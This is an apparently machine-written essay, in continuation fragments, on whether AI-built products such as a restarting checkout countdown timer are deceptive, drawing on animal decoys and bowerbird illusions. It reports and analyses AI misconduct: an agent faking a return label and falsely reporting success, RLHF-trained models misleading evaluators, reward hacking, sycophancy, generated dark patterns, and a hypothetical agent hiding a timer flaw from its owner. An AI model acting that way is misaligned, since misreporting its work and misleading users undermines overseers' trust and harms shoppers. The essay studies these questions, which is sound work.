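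Version (e), the bug, tests the reply. On the outcome view, the page is deceptive. This is a reasonable verdict on the product, since the shoppers are just as wrong about the discount and the shop has just as much reason to remove the clock. It would be a bad verdict on the agent, which was trying to build an honest timer. The reply therefore works, but it limits the view to whether the page is deceptive and leaves open whether the AI deceives anyone. Some people will find "deceptive" too strong for a broken clock and prefer "misleading". Either word is fine as long as nobody draws conclusions about the maker from it.

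A test for deception can ignore intention and still exclude honest errors. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps and compared what they told users with records of what they had seen and done. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Only the second report counts as deceptive under the test. The test also accounts for timing, since an agent cannot know the result of running code before it has run.

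By this standard, the agent in version (e) made an honest error if it never saw the clock restart. If it saw the restart during testing and still told the shop that the timer worked, it deceived the shop. However, applying the standard requires a record of the agent's work, which a shopper does not have. The standard also covers what the agent tells its user, not what the finished page leads others to believe.

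On the outcome view, the page in versions (a) to (d) is again deceptive about when the discount ends, for shoppers who trust the clock. The shop's request and the agent's notes make no difference. The same clock would no longer be deceptive if the shop explained under it that the discount restarts with every visit, and shoppers read this.

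## How deception passes from a built thing to its maker

Under the outcome view, we can judge whether the checkout page is deceptive, but not whether the agent that built it deceives anyone. Some animals also build objects that mislead others, and biologists often call the animal deceptive as well as the object. Their studies show what kind of evidence supports calling the builder deceptive, and how much is needed.

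### Decoys on spider webs

Spiders of the genus *Cyclosa* decorate their orb webs with silk-wrapped packets of prey remains or egg sacs. The biologists Ling Tseng and I-Min Tso studied one species, *Cyclosa mulmeinensis*, on an island off Taiwan. According to Live Science's *Spider Builds Body Double to Catch Prey*, they confirmed that the packets match the spider's body in size and color, then filmed webs to see where wasps, the spiders' main predators, would strike. Huang and Caro (2023) report in *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* that with decoys present, the share of wasp attacks aimed at the spider fell from 75 percent to about 32 percent.

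The packets also make a web easier to see. Wasps were twice as likely to attack a web with at least two packets as a web with one or none. If a group of webs with one packet or none drew 100 attacks, 75 would be aimed at the spiders, while a similar group with two or more packets would draw 200 attacks, 64 of them aimed at the spiders. The decoys would therefore spare the spiders only about one attack in seven. Tseng and Tso think this slight advantage is enough for natural selection to maintain the behavior.

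Young *Cyclosa ginnaga* spiders put white silk discs on their webs. To people, the disc and the spider's own coloring together look like a bird dropping. When researchers disrupted this resemblance, wasps became four times more likely to attack, according to Asian Scientist's *Orb-Web Spiders Masquerade As Bird Poo* (2014).

Web decorations may do more than mislead predators. *Detritus decorations of an orb-weaving spider, Cyclosa mulmeinensis (Thorell)* (Tan and Li, 2009) describes field experiments in which prey remains on *Cyclosa confusa* webs misled predators and did not attract insects. But *Cyclosa Menge, 1866 (Araneidae) Orb‐Weavers Build Stabilimenta That Resemble Larger Spiders* (Olah, Torres and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence that decorations in this genus attract prey or strengthen the web in bad weather.

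Olah and colleagues also published the first formal scientific record of *Cyclosa* spiders that arrange debris into what looks like a larger spider. They measured 48 of these spiders in Peru. The abdomen was 2.5 millimeters long on average, while the central mass of debris was 8.2 millimeters wide and had about five projections resembling legs. The spiders cut some pieces of debris, apparently the larger ones, out of the web and flicked them away. They also shook the figure when a person approached. Six spiders in the Philippines had built similar figures.

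Nobody has tested whether the shape protects the spider. Olah and colleagues suggest that it might deter helicopter damselflies, which hunt small web-building spiders and avoid large ones. They also say predators might mistake the figure for a bird dropping, since its projections mostly hang downward. So far, only humans have judged that the figure looks like a spider, and predators may not see it that way. For *Cyclosa mulmeinensis*, by contrast, the wasps' strikes are evidence that the packets mislead them.

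### Worthless gifts wrapped in silk

A male *Pisaura mirabilis* spider courts a female by offering her an insect wrapped in silk, and mates with her while she eats it. Some males wrap something with no food value. When researchers opened 16 gifts carried by males in the field, 38 percent contained only empty remains of prey.

In *Worthless donations*, Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011) ran 20 trials in each of four groups. They gave males a protein-enriched fly, an ordinary fly, a choice of inedible items (cotton balls, dried flower heads and prey leftovers), or nothing. Not every male given the inedible items made a gift of them.

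| What the male offered | Males that mated |
|---|---|
| Protein-enriched fly | 20 of 20 |
| Ordinary fly | 20 of 20 |
| Wrapped inedible item | 12 of 13 |
| No gift, although inedible items were available | 1 of 6 |
| No gift, with nothing available | 9 of 20 |

Males offering worthless gifts mated nearly as often as males offering real ones. The females tried to feed on the cotton balls and left them wet. They then cut sperm transfer short, which puts a male at a disadvantage against the female's other mates. Every female that received a fly kept it after mating, but only one kept a worthless gift. Albo and colleagues conclude that a female cannot judge a gift until she has fed on it for a while, and by then mating has begun.

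Females given worthless gifts laid about as many eggs and lived about as long as the others, although a single meal may have been too small to make a difference. These results therefore do not show the harm to the receiver that Skyrms requires, though the male clearly benefits.

Albo and colleagues think wrapping evolved because it gives the male a firmer grip on the gift and prolongs mating, and that it made deception possible by hiding the contents. Wrapping is therefore not deceptive in itself. On the functional view, the question is whether males wrap inedible items because doing so gets them matings from females that expect food. The results make that plausible, but the study did not test whether males inherit a tendency to do it, and a male without prey may simply wrap whatever he can find.

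### Does a bower convey anything false?

Male great bowerbirds in Australia build an avenue of sticks that opens onto a court covered with stones, shells and bones. They put small objects near the avenue and larger ones farther away. Because distant things look smaller, a female standing in the avenue sees an even pattern, an illusion called forced perspective.

Male great bowerbirds quickly restore the arrangement by size when it is removed. In *How do great bowerbirds construct perspective illusions?* (2017), Kelley and Endler cleared one court at each of 14 bowers. The males put back the first object after 45 minutes on average. At the ten bowers where they could measure the early stages, every male had recreated the arrangement within the first ten objects. Their earlier paper, *Illusions promote mating success in great bowerbirds* (2012), reported that a male's mating success is related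 to how the arrangement looks from inside the avenue.

The court thus influences the female, and the male benefits, but it is much less clear that she comes to represent anything falsely. According to Scientific American's *In Bowerbird Romance, Master Illusionists Get the Girls*, the arrangement makes the objects seem uniform in size and the court seem smaller than it is. That might make the colored objects he waves at her look more impressive. But in Sheridan's *In birds, masters of illusion are lucky in love* (2012), Endler says that better perspective brings more mates and "we do not know why". The arrangement might only hold her attention, since females usually watch for about two minutes before mating.

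The illusion could even give a female accurate information about the male, if only a capable male can maintain a regular court. *Male great bowerbirds create forced perspective illusions with consistently different individual quality* (2012) raises the possibility that such structures are more reliable signals than parts of the body.

An illusion also need not affect the choice that follows. In *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements*, Bateson, Tovée and colleagues (2014) showed people composite photographs of groups of women. People judged a woman of medium size to be thinner when larger women surrounded her, but they did not find her any more or less attractive. Small real differences in size, though, strongly affected how attractive people found a woman.

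On the mimicry account, the bower is deceptive only if its function is to make the female represent something falsely, such as the size of what the male displays. If its function is to hold her attention or show his skill, it creates an illusion without being deceptive. Similarly, a moving banner on a web page may keep shoppers there and raise sales without giving them a false belief about the offer.

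### When a built object is a trait of its builder

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a reason to treat some built objects as belonging to the animal that builds them. Spurrett's *The Extended Cuckoo* explains that an organism's phenotype is the expression of its genes in its form, physiology and behavior, and that biologists traditionally took it to end at the skin. Dawkins argued in 1982 that this boundary is arbitrary. A gene can spread by giving a male bird of paradise an attractive blue feather, or by causing a male bowerbird to paint his bower with crushed blue berries. Because the bower helps a gene spread just as the feather does, Dawkins counted it as part of the male's *extended phenotype*. Why Evolution Is True's *Crafty Peruvian spider builds its own decoy* (2012) applies the term to the spider-shaped figures.

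If a decoy is a trait of the spider, the spider deceives with its decoy much as a stick insect deceives with its body. No further argument is needed to attribute the decoy's deception to the spider. But extended phenotype theory does not establish that an object is deceptive, since a beaver's dam, which misleads no one, is also an extended phenotype.

The animal cases suggest three conditions that support attributing an object's deception to its builder:

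- **Stable disposition:** the builder reliably tends to make such objects, and in animals the tendency is heritable.
- **Selection through the target:** the tendency exists because of how the objects mislead their targets.
- **Returning benefit:** the builder gains from the targets' mistake.

*Cyclosa mulmeinensis* comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Decoy-building is typical of its genus, wasps attack the decoys, and the spider survives slightly more often. The great bowerbird meets the conditions of stable disposition and returning benefit, but nobody has shown that its behavior persists because it misleads females.

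If a trait must have been selected because of its effect on the target, by-product effects don't count. Tan and Elgar (2021), in *Motion*, give the example of male manakins, small forest birds whose showy courtship dance informs females. The dance can also reveal the male to predators, but it did not evolve to inform them. Likewise, an object can mislead a passer-by in a way unrelated to why its builder makes such objects.

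How much each condition matters depends on the view of deception. The sender-benefit view requires a benefit to return to the maker, whereas the functional view treats that benefit only as evidence and relies on selection. For people, intention can replace selection, so someone who forges a letter for the first time is already a deceiver.

### When one animal builds for another

Sometimes the builder gets no benefit from what it builds. *Host manipulation by an ichneumonid spider ectoparasitoid*, by Takasuka, Yasui and colleagues, describes a wasp, *Reclinervellus nielseni*, whose young live on the spider *Cyclosa argenteoalba*. The wasp causes the spider to turn its web into a more durable structure that protects the wasp's cocoon. The spider does this using web-building behavior it already has.

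Dawkins's central claim is that an animal's behavior tends to favor the survival of the genes "for" that behavior, even if those genes are in another animal's body. The altered web therefore belongs to the wasp's extended phenotype, although the spider built it. Manipulation also works from a distance. Reed warblers in England bring more food to the nest when they hear recordings of a begging cuckoo chick, whatever is in the nest. Spurrett complains that philosophers who borrow Dawkins's idea usually mention the spider in its web and neglect the cuckoo, although parasites take up far more of Dawkins's book.

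The cocoon web protects the wasp and, as far as the study shows, misleads no one, so it illustrates only that a built object can be a trait of something other than its builder. Version (c), where the shop orders a false timer, is similar. The shop, like the wasp, starts the process and gets the benefit, while the agent, like the spider, contributes a skill it already had. The comparison is imperfect because the wasp's control over the spider evolved, while the shop has no such history with the agent and the timer is the shop's own because of the shop's intention.

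### The parties behind the checkout page

Besides the shop and the model, an AI-built page has contributions from the people whose pages the model learned from, the company that developed the model, and often a separate deploying firm, which sells the agent as a service and writes its standing instructions.

| Party | Contribution to the false timer | Gain when a shopper falls for it |
|---|---|---|
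| Earlier human designers | Built the false timers from which the model learned | None |
| Developer | Chose the training data and the rewards | At most indirect, through fees |
| Model, running as the agent | Wrote the code | Success at the task, if the task was to raise sales |
| Deploying firm | Wrote the agent's standing instructions | At most indirect, through fees |
| Commissioner (the shop) | Asked for the page and put it online | The sale |
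| Target (the shopper) | Trusted the clock | None |

The earlier designers have no part in deceiving this shop's customers, even if they deceived their own. Copying a design also doesn't excuse whoever copies it. Kelley and Endler think that young bowerbirds may learn to build by watching mature males, and a court built that way would still be the young male's own display. Similarly, a model that learned to make false timers from pages written by people could have acquired a disposition of its own.

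Experiments can test whether the builder or the materials determine an illusion, but bowerbird research shows how such an experiment can go wrong. Researchers gave males the objects from another male's court. The new courts resembled the donors' courts, which suggested that the materials mattered most. But some of the donated collections contained objects of nearly equal size, from which no male could have built a steep size gradient. In a follow-up, researchers swapped objects only between bowers with a similar range of sizes, and each male's new court closely matched his old one.

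To test whether deception comes from the model or the request, researchers could give several models the same request and give one model several different requests. If only one model adds false countdown timers to a shop's website, and does so whatever the shop asks for, the disposition belongs to that model. If every model adds them once an instruction mentions sales, the instruction explains more of the behavior. The ChatGPT experiment by Krauß and colleagues used a single model, so it cannot separate these explanations. But deceptive designs became more common once participants asked for better business results, which shows that the request matters.

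In version (a) of the timer case, the shop asks only for a checkout page. But if the deploying firm's standing instructions tell the agent to increase sales for the firm's customers, the agent has in effect received the request in version (b), perhaps without the shop knowing. On the sender-benefit view, this could change the verdict on the agent even though the shop's request is the same.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

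The decoy-building spider has the disposition to build decoys, survives because of it and passes it on. In the AI case, different parties fill these roles. The model has whatever disposition there is, the developer shaped it through training, and the shop that commissioned the work collects the money. The commissioner is therefore usually the one who meets the condition of returning benefit. The agent may benefit from succeeding at its task, but in a much weaker sense than the spider benefits from surviving a wasp attack.

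A second difference is that an animal's targets affect whether its deception persists. Wasps that strike a packet leave the spider alive to build more, while *Pisaura* females that cut mating short reduce the benefit of offering a worthless gift. Shoppers don't influence a model this way unless sales figures or complaints feed into its training. They can stop buying from the shop, but the model will build the next shop's page in the same way. The people and programs that scored the model's work in training selected its behavior, and whether their scores favored misleading products is a separate empirical question.

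These differences weaken the case for calling the model a deceiver, but they don't show that everyone else is blameless. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Judith Simon counts misleading content made with generative AI as deception whether or not anyone intended it. One of her reasons is that this makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She compares it with discrimination, where a practice can count as discriminatory because of its unequal effects on different groups, without proof of intent. Simon concedes that dropping intention blurs the line between deception and mistake, but thinks the ethical gain is worth it.

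The comparison with discrimination supports holding developers accountable for effects, but it doesn't show that the developer or the model deceived anyone. A developer that ignored repeated evidence of false timers would still bear some responsibility, even if every timer began as an error. Legal responsibility is a further question, because the law has its own tests for each party in the chain.

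### Three results for the timer

An artifact can be deceptive even though the AI that built it is not a deceiver. Version (a) is the best example, if the agent added the clock only because checkout pages often have one. The outcome view supports calling the page deceptive, and the agent is not a deceiver on the intentional or sender-benefit view. The functional view can support both verdicts if the clock copies a design that other shops kept because it misled people, and if training did not favor such clocks for that effect. The bug in version (e) is also an example, but only on the outcome view.

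An AI system can also be the instrument of a human deceiver, as in version (c). This is true under both the intentional and sender-benefit views, at least if the agent would have built whatever the shop ordered. Under the functional view, the shop is also a deceiver, but the agent's status is disputed. Roff argues that an AI system without a theory of mind can only be a human's tool, which would make every case of intentional deception a case of this kind.

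It is wrong to call the agent an instrument, however, if it understands what the clock will do to shoppers and could have objected. An agent that recognizes the order as a trick is closer to a programmer who knowingly builds a false timer on the boss's orders than to the wasp's spider, which doesn't understand what its altered web is for. Version (c) is therefore a clear case of an instrument only when the agent does not represent the shoppers' mistake, or when representing it makes no difference to what the agent builds.

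In version (d), the AI itself deceives if it was relying on the false belief predicted in its notes to raise sales. Both the intentional and functional views then support that verdict. The sender-benefit view does not require that condition, and on that view the AI also deceives in version (b), as long as the prospect of sales explains why the timer is there. The shop may also be a deceiver if it notices that the timer restarts and keeps it that way for the extra sales.

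The agent may also deceive the shop's owner. Suppose the owner in version (d) wants more sales but would reject a false timer. The agent delivers the page with a summary that mentions "a ten-minute offer timer" but not that the timer restarts. The owner opens the page once, sees the clock running and approves the page, believing that the timer tracks a real deadline. The owner and the shoppers now both hold false beliefs, but whether the agent deceived one does not settle whether it deceived the other. The agent might mislead the owner to get the page approved without having any plan about shoppers.

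On the intentional view, the test is whether the agent would have mentioned the restart if the owner had been certain to approve the page anyway. If it would have, it left the restart out to get approval. If its summaries are always that short, it probably left the restart out for some other reason.

The sender-benefit view applies more easily to the owner than to the shoppers. A shopper's purchase brings the agent little or nothing, but the owner's approval completes the agent's task, so the agent benefits from the response of the person it misled. The delivered page resembles the male spider's wrapped gift in that the recipient accepts it on its appearance, and the maker benefits even if the contents are worthless. Unlike the female spider, who must start feeding to find out what she has received, the owner could discover the restart by reloading the page before approving it.

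## Whether training gives AI products the function of misleading

On the functional view, a coding agent that adds a false timer without intending to mislead anyone deceives only if training favored such timers because they mislead. Training could do this in three ways. A model might copy a design that shops kept because it misled their customers. Evaluators might reward outputs that mislead the evaluators themselves. Or training might produce a general disposition to mislead, which would give the function of misleading even to things the model had never built before. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* lists similar sources: imitation of training data, badly specified rewards, and goals that a model carries into situations where its developers did not want them.

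### Copying a design that misled people

Suppose many shops used countdown clocks that restart and kept them because shoppers believed them, and a model learned to write code partly from those shops' pages. The clock it now writes for a new shop exists partly because earlier clocks misled people, which resembles inheriting a function. But the model learned from those pages by predicting text, and it would have learned a common spelling mistake just as readily, so whether the clocks misled anyone made no difference at this stage of training.

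Despite this indifference, a product could still inherit the function of misleading. An animal's cells copy harmful genes as faithfully as useful ones, yet a young stick insect's shape has the same function as its parents' shape. Birds selected that shape, and the cells only passed it on. Shops could likewise have selected the restarting clock, and the model could have passed it on. The new page would then be deceptive, but the model would not be a deceiver, just as the insect's cells do not deceive birds by copying its DNA.

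The clock might also have a more innocent origin, such as a programming tutorial that starts a clock at ten minutes on every visit so that readers can watch it run. A model that reproduced this teaching example would make a clock that misleads shoppers without having the function of misleading them. Because a model blends a very large number of examples, it may be impossible to tell which ones a particular clock came from.

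An inherited function can also lapse, since Artiga and Paternotte count only recent effects. If shoppers stopped believing such clocks and shops dropped them, a model might still produce them, but only because old pages remained in its training data.

### Rewarding outputs that mislead the evaluator

Reward can do more than pass on a function, because it selects among the model's own outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's judgments of a model's outputs. The experiment tested small models that are now old on question answering and programming. The programming task is more relevant here because a program is an artifact.

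The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by rewarding the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

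Training raised the share of programs that the students approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6 percent of the earlier programs and 47.9 percent of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless.

The later programs were harder to read. The faulty ones had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complex logic. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. On one problem, the earlier program passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests, and its error was easy to find. The later program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set but passed every test the student wrote.

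The experiment shows that training with a weak check can produce programs that mislead people, but not that training favored the programs *because* they misled people. No person judged them during training, and the reward came from two automatic tests, which have no beliefs. The survey allows an evaluation program to count as the receiver of a deceptive signal. But Artiga and Paternotte's later account requires the target to represent something falsely, which is hard to say of a test that only compares an output with the expected answer.

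### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found serious flaws. In the question-answering task, the model had to answer questions about a story, but the training program cut off most of the text. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text was not enough to find the answer. The reward model, a second model that scored the answers, never received the story. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

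Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of this task with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. They did not repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers.

The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The training program cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which are small pieces of text. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write dense code to stay within that limit. If so, the code was hard for the students to read as a by-product of the length limit.

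In a forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. Both sides accept that optimizing for people's approval can create an incentive to mislead them, but they disagree about how well this experiment represents ordinary training.

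### When the evaluator learns the outcome

A study of shopping advice gives better evidence about why misleading outputs earn rewards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. During training, a larger language model simulated customers who asked about products, decided whether to buy one and chose which of two chatbots had served them better. Depending on the condition, they made that choice either immediately after the buying decision or after learning its outcome, such as whether the product met their requirements.

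In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate judgments falsely said that two of them did, while the one trained on later judgments said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. The participants rated the service out of five, once before and once after they learned whether their purchase met the requirements:

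| When the evaluator judged the chatbot in training | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating after learning it | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After learning the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at these would have had little reason to prefer either one. Their training differed in how much the evaluator knew when it judged them. The advice became less reliable when the evaluator could be fooled, which suggests that false claims earned rewards by misleading it.

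The study is better evidence than the programming experiment for applying the functional view to AI, but it concerns conversation rather than products an AI builds. The chatbot's advice misled the person it was talking to, and an evaluator in that same position had supplied the reward during training, whereas a misleading checkout page affects shoppers who had no part in training. Another limitation is that the evaluator was a language model, although real people later used the chatbots.

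*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80 percent of its responses received the top rating, a 48 percent increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected truths). Approval and misleading language increased together, but the comparison does not separate the two because no second model had evaluators who were harder to fool.

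### A new trick from a general disposition

Training cannot reward every misleading feature that an agent might later invent, but it might select a general way of producing them. A cuttlefish that settles on a chessboard may produce a pattern that no cuttlefish has shown before. The pattern still has the function of concealing the animal, because the mechanism that produces it has that function. Millikan calls this a derived function. An agent's first false progress bar could likewise have the derived function of misleading if training had selected a disposition to mislead.

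There is evidence that what models learn from rewards can spread to other tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a 2025 finding by the AI company Anthropic. Models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks, earning rewards without doing the tasks as intended, went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Liang and colleagues also tested their models on subjects outside shopping, using a measure of how well a model avoids making things up. The original model scored 0.44. The model trained on immediate judgments scored 0.43 and the one trained on judgments made after the outcomes were known scored 0.50, so the improvement in honesty carried over more clearly than the damage.

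A behavior does not gain a function just by spreading to new situations. If a model learns to cheat on coding tests and later misleads shoppers, training may never have rewarded anything that misled people. Misleading shoppers could be a side effect of how the model learned to cheat.

A disposition that appears in conversation may also be absent from an agent's work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model will do. A questionnaire gives the model a short description and often a few possible answers, while an agent has to work out which facts matter in long, untidy streams of information and act through tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see the same weakness in current methods of training models to behave well.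 Shopping advice is closer to real use than a questionnaire, but it still involves far less than building a website.

### Is misleading only a by-product of approval?

The main objection is that training selects only for approval. When a misleading output earns approval, the misleading part is a by-product, like the thumping of a heart. So a false timer might be common in the pages a model builds, and fool many people, without having the function of fooling them.

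This objection relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) explains it with Sober's example of a toy cylinder. The toy has three levels, separated by two layers with holes, and the lower layer has smaller holes. Small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls start at the top. After shaking, all the red balls are at the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls, but selection *for* small ones, since color had nothing to do with the result.

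Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together. If the same were true of training, there would be no fact about whether a model's outputs succeeded because they misled people or because of some other trait that always accompanied misleading. Sober (2008) answers that the facts about selection include what caused it. A toy can select marbles for roundness and not for redness, even if all the round marbles are red and all the red ones are round. Two features of a web page may likewise always appear together, but only one of them may cause the evaluator to approve it.

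The comparison with the toy also reveals a weakness in the objection. Approval corresponds to reaching the bottom, which is the result of the sorting, rather than to size, which causes that result. Correct programs also receive approval, and nobody concludes that their correctness is only a by-product. The claim that training selects for approval leaves open which properties of the outputs earned it.

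Artiga reports a related argument by the philosophers Goode and Griffiths about frogs, which snap at small dark moving objects that are usually flies. One common way to decide what the frog's visual state represents is to ask what would have evolved if those objects had not usually been flies. Goode and Griffiths object that this method leads to an absurd answer. If flies had not improved frogs' chances of survival and reproduction, frogs would have evolved to detect something else that did. The state would then represent only "a fitness-enhancing thing", and so would every other representation in nature. An account that gives every trained behavior only the function of winning approval is uninformative in the same way.

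Krstić's distinction between result and function gives a more direct reply. Approval would be only the result of a misleading output, as food is for the predatory firefly, and the output's function could still be to mislead. This reply works only if outputs won approval by misleading, and the distinction cannot establish that this happened with a particular model.

We can often tell whether training gave an output the function of misleading by asking whether the evaluator would have approved it without being misled. A customer who knew that the television lacked 8K resolution would not have praised the advice to buy it, and someone who saw the fault in a program would not have approved it. In both cases approval depends on a false belief. But if an evaluator likes a timer because it makes the page look lively, the false belief doesn't affect the score.

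### Sycophancy as a conditioned response

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is harder to classify. Thormann suggests that it may arise simply because contradicting users leads to poor ratings, without the model having any desire for users to believe something false. It would then be what Smith and colleagues call conditioned deception, in which a system has learned or evolved a fixed response. They describe such a system as "executing a particular response to training" and exclude these cases from their study of strategic deception.

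That is a good reason to deny that sycophancy is strategic, but it could still be deceptive on the functional view. An opossum's playing dead is also a fixed response, and its function is still to mislead predators. Whether sycophancy has such a function depends on why users reward agreement. Some may simply enjoy it and would give the same rating if they knew that the model agreed with everyone, in which case their false beliefs are a by-product. But a poet who asks for an honest opinion values praise only if it seems sincere. If such users give the high ratings, training favors agreement because agreement misleads them.

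The same questions apply to an evaluator who gives the checkout page a high score. If the evaluator believes that the offer is really ending, misleading the evaluator helped to earn the score. This would give the timer the function of misleading, and Krstić holds that such a function need not be to mislead anyone in particular. On this view, the shoppers who later believe the timer are deceived too.

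An evaluator may also notice that the clock restarts and approve of it because it will bring in sales. Training then favors the timer for its expected effect on shoppers, even though nobody was misled during training. An automatic score based on real purchases could also favor the timer, because shoppers' mistakes would directly raise the reward. So a model's products could acquire the function of misleading even if its evaluators were impossible to fool.

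### An experiment that would help decide

To separate these possibilities, researchers could train matched copies of one model with evaluators who differ only in how easily they can be fooled. All the copies would practice on the same requests for shop pages, and each request would include the true terms of the offer. The first group of evaluators would look at each page for a few minutes, as a busy shop owner might. The second would see the same page with an accurate account of how it behaves, including what the timer does on a second visit. Both groups would answer the same question, such as how well the page serves a shop that wants to treat its customers honestly. The question mentions honesty because informed evaluators who cared only about sales might knowingly reward false timers.

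A third copy would receive no such training, so that researchers could tell whether the first group had encouraged false timers or the second group had discouraged them. All three copies would then build pages for new shops, and researchers would check the code and test the pages on shoppers.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| False timers become more common only with evaluators who can be fooled | They earned rewards by misleading evaluators, so adding them has acquired the function of misleading |
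| They become more common to the same degree with both groups | Something else about the timers earned the reward, and misleading evaluators was a by-product |
| They are equally common in all three copies | The reward made no difference, so any function must come from copying |
| They become rarer with informed evaluators but otherwise stay the same | The other evaluators failed to remove a copied habit, but did not encourage it |
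| The copy trained with evaluators who can be fooled also misleads in new ways, for example with invented rows in a data set | Training may have selected a general disposition, which could give new artifacts their function |

The fourth result would be the hardest to interpret. On Garson's theory, a thing can acquire a function by lasting longer than its rivals. If evaluators who can be fooled removed the obvious tricks but left the hidden ones, the hidden tricks would have survived because they misled the evaluators. Researchers could check this by comparing how often each copy used obvious and hidden falsehoods.

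They would also need to rule out incompetence. A model that is merely bad at programming should make mistakes in both directions, including clocks that end a real offer too late and pages that hide a discount the shop wanted to advertise. If nearly all the errors made the offer look better or more urgent than it was, incompetence would be a poor explanation.

Wen and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment. They also trained models with a reward for passing the full set of tests, which a faulty program could not earn by passing two easy ones. The resulting programs were more often correct, and wrongly accepted programs increased much less than with the weak reward. This fits the idea that weaknesses in the check produced the misleading programs. But the full set of tests also gave the models better information about how to program, so the comparison does not isolate the effect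 of making the check harder for faulty programs to pass.

A developer could begin with records it already has. It could compare saved copies of a model from before and after reward training to see whether false timers became more common. It could also review the pages that evaluators scored, and any reasons they gave, to see whether they noticed the restart. If they didn't, the developer could show the same pages to new evaluators, tell half of them about the restart, and see how much lower that half scored the pages.

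## What studies of AI-built pages, code and files found

Training records are usually private, but anyone can ask a model for a web page and examine the result. Two research teams have done this with pages for online shops. A third team gave agents tasks they could not complete and checked what the agents delivered, and a fourth collected cases that users had posted online. Most of the models studied are now old, so the percentages in these studies are a poor guide to today's systems.

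### Deceptive designs in shop pages

In the ChatGPT experiment with a fictitious shoe shop, Krauß and colleagues strictly enforced the rule that requests be neutral. They kept 20 of 50 submissions, dropping incomplete ones and any in which the participant mentioned a design element such as a button, asked for a specific change such as enlarging something, or used a word like "force".

Six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive design. The third versions averaged five each, with a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts that might be fake (18), visual emphasis that steered shoppers toward one option (17), limited-time messages (11) and customer testimonials (11). Low-stock messages (7) and countdown timers (on two pages) were less common.

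ChatGPT often explained how a design would influence shoppers, but only four of the 20 conversations contained anything close to a caution. In one, ChatGPT suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance but added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In another, it had invented customer reviews and advised adjusting them to reflect real feedback "if available". Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their page, and only four objected to it on moral grounds.

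The experiment had no comparison group with two rounds of requests for some other improvement, such as a clearer layout. The increase between drafts might therefore come from the requests for sales or from adding more to the page each time.

Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying the instructions. They asked four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) for 15 components of a shop's website, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a banner with current deals. Some requests included nine rules that favored the business, such as "Maximize conversion rate". Others included seven usability rules, such as giving users clear feedback, and the rest included no rules. They repeated every combination six times, which produced 1,080 components. Annotators with a background in interaction design used a published classification to look for deceptive designs,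 and a design counted only if at least two of them found it.

Of the 1,080 components, 55.8 percent contained at least one deceptive design and 30.6 percent contained two or more. The business rules raised the share by 15.8 percentage points. The usability rules lowered it by 5.8 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

In a second study, Gemini and DeepSeek built 216 more components under three new sets of instructions. The comparison figures come from the first study's components of the same six types by the same two models:

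| Instructions | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Nine business rules | 68.3% | Not tested |
| Seven usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | Not tested | 48.6% |
| Six rules on what counts as deceptive | Not tested | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values, such as privacy and informed consent | Not tested | 38.9% |

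The human-values rules did best, but the differences in the second study could be due to chance. All of the improvement under these rules came from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 to 11 of 36 components, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

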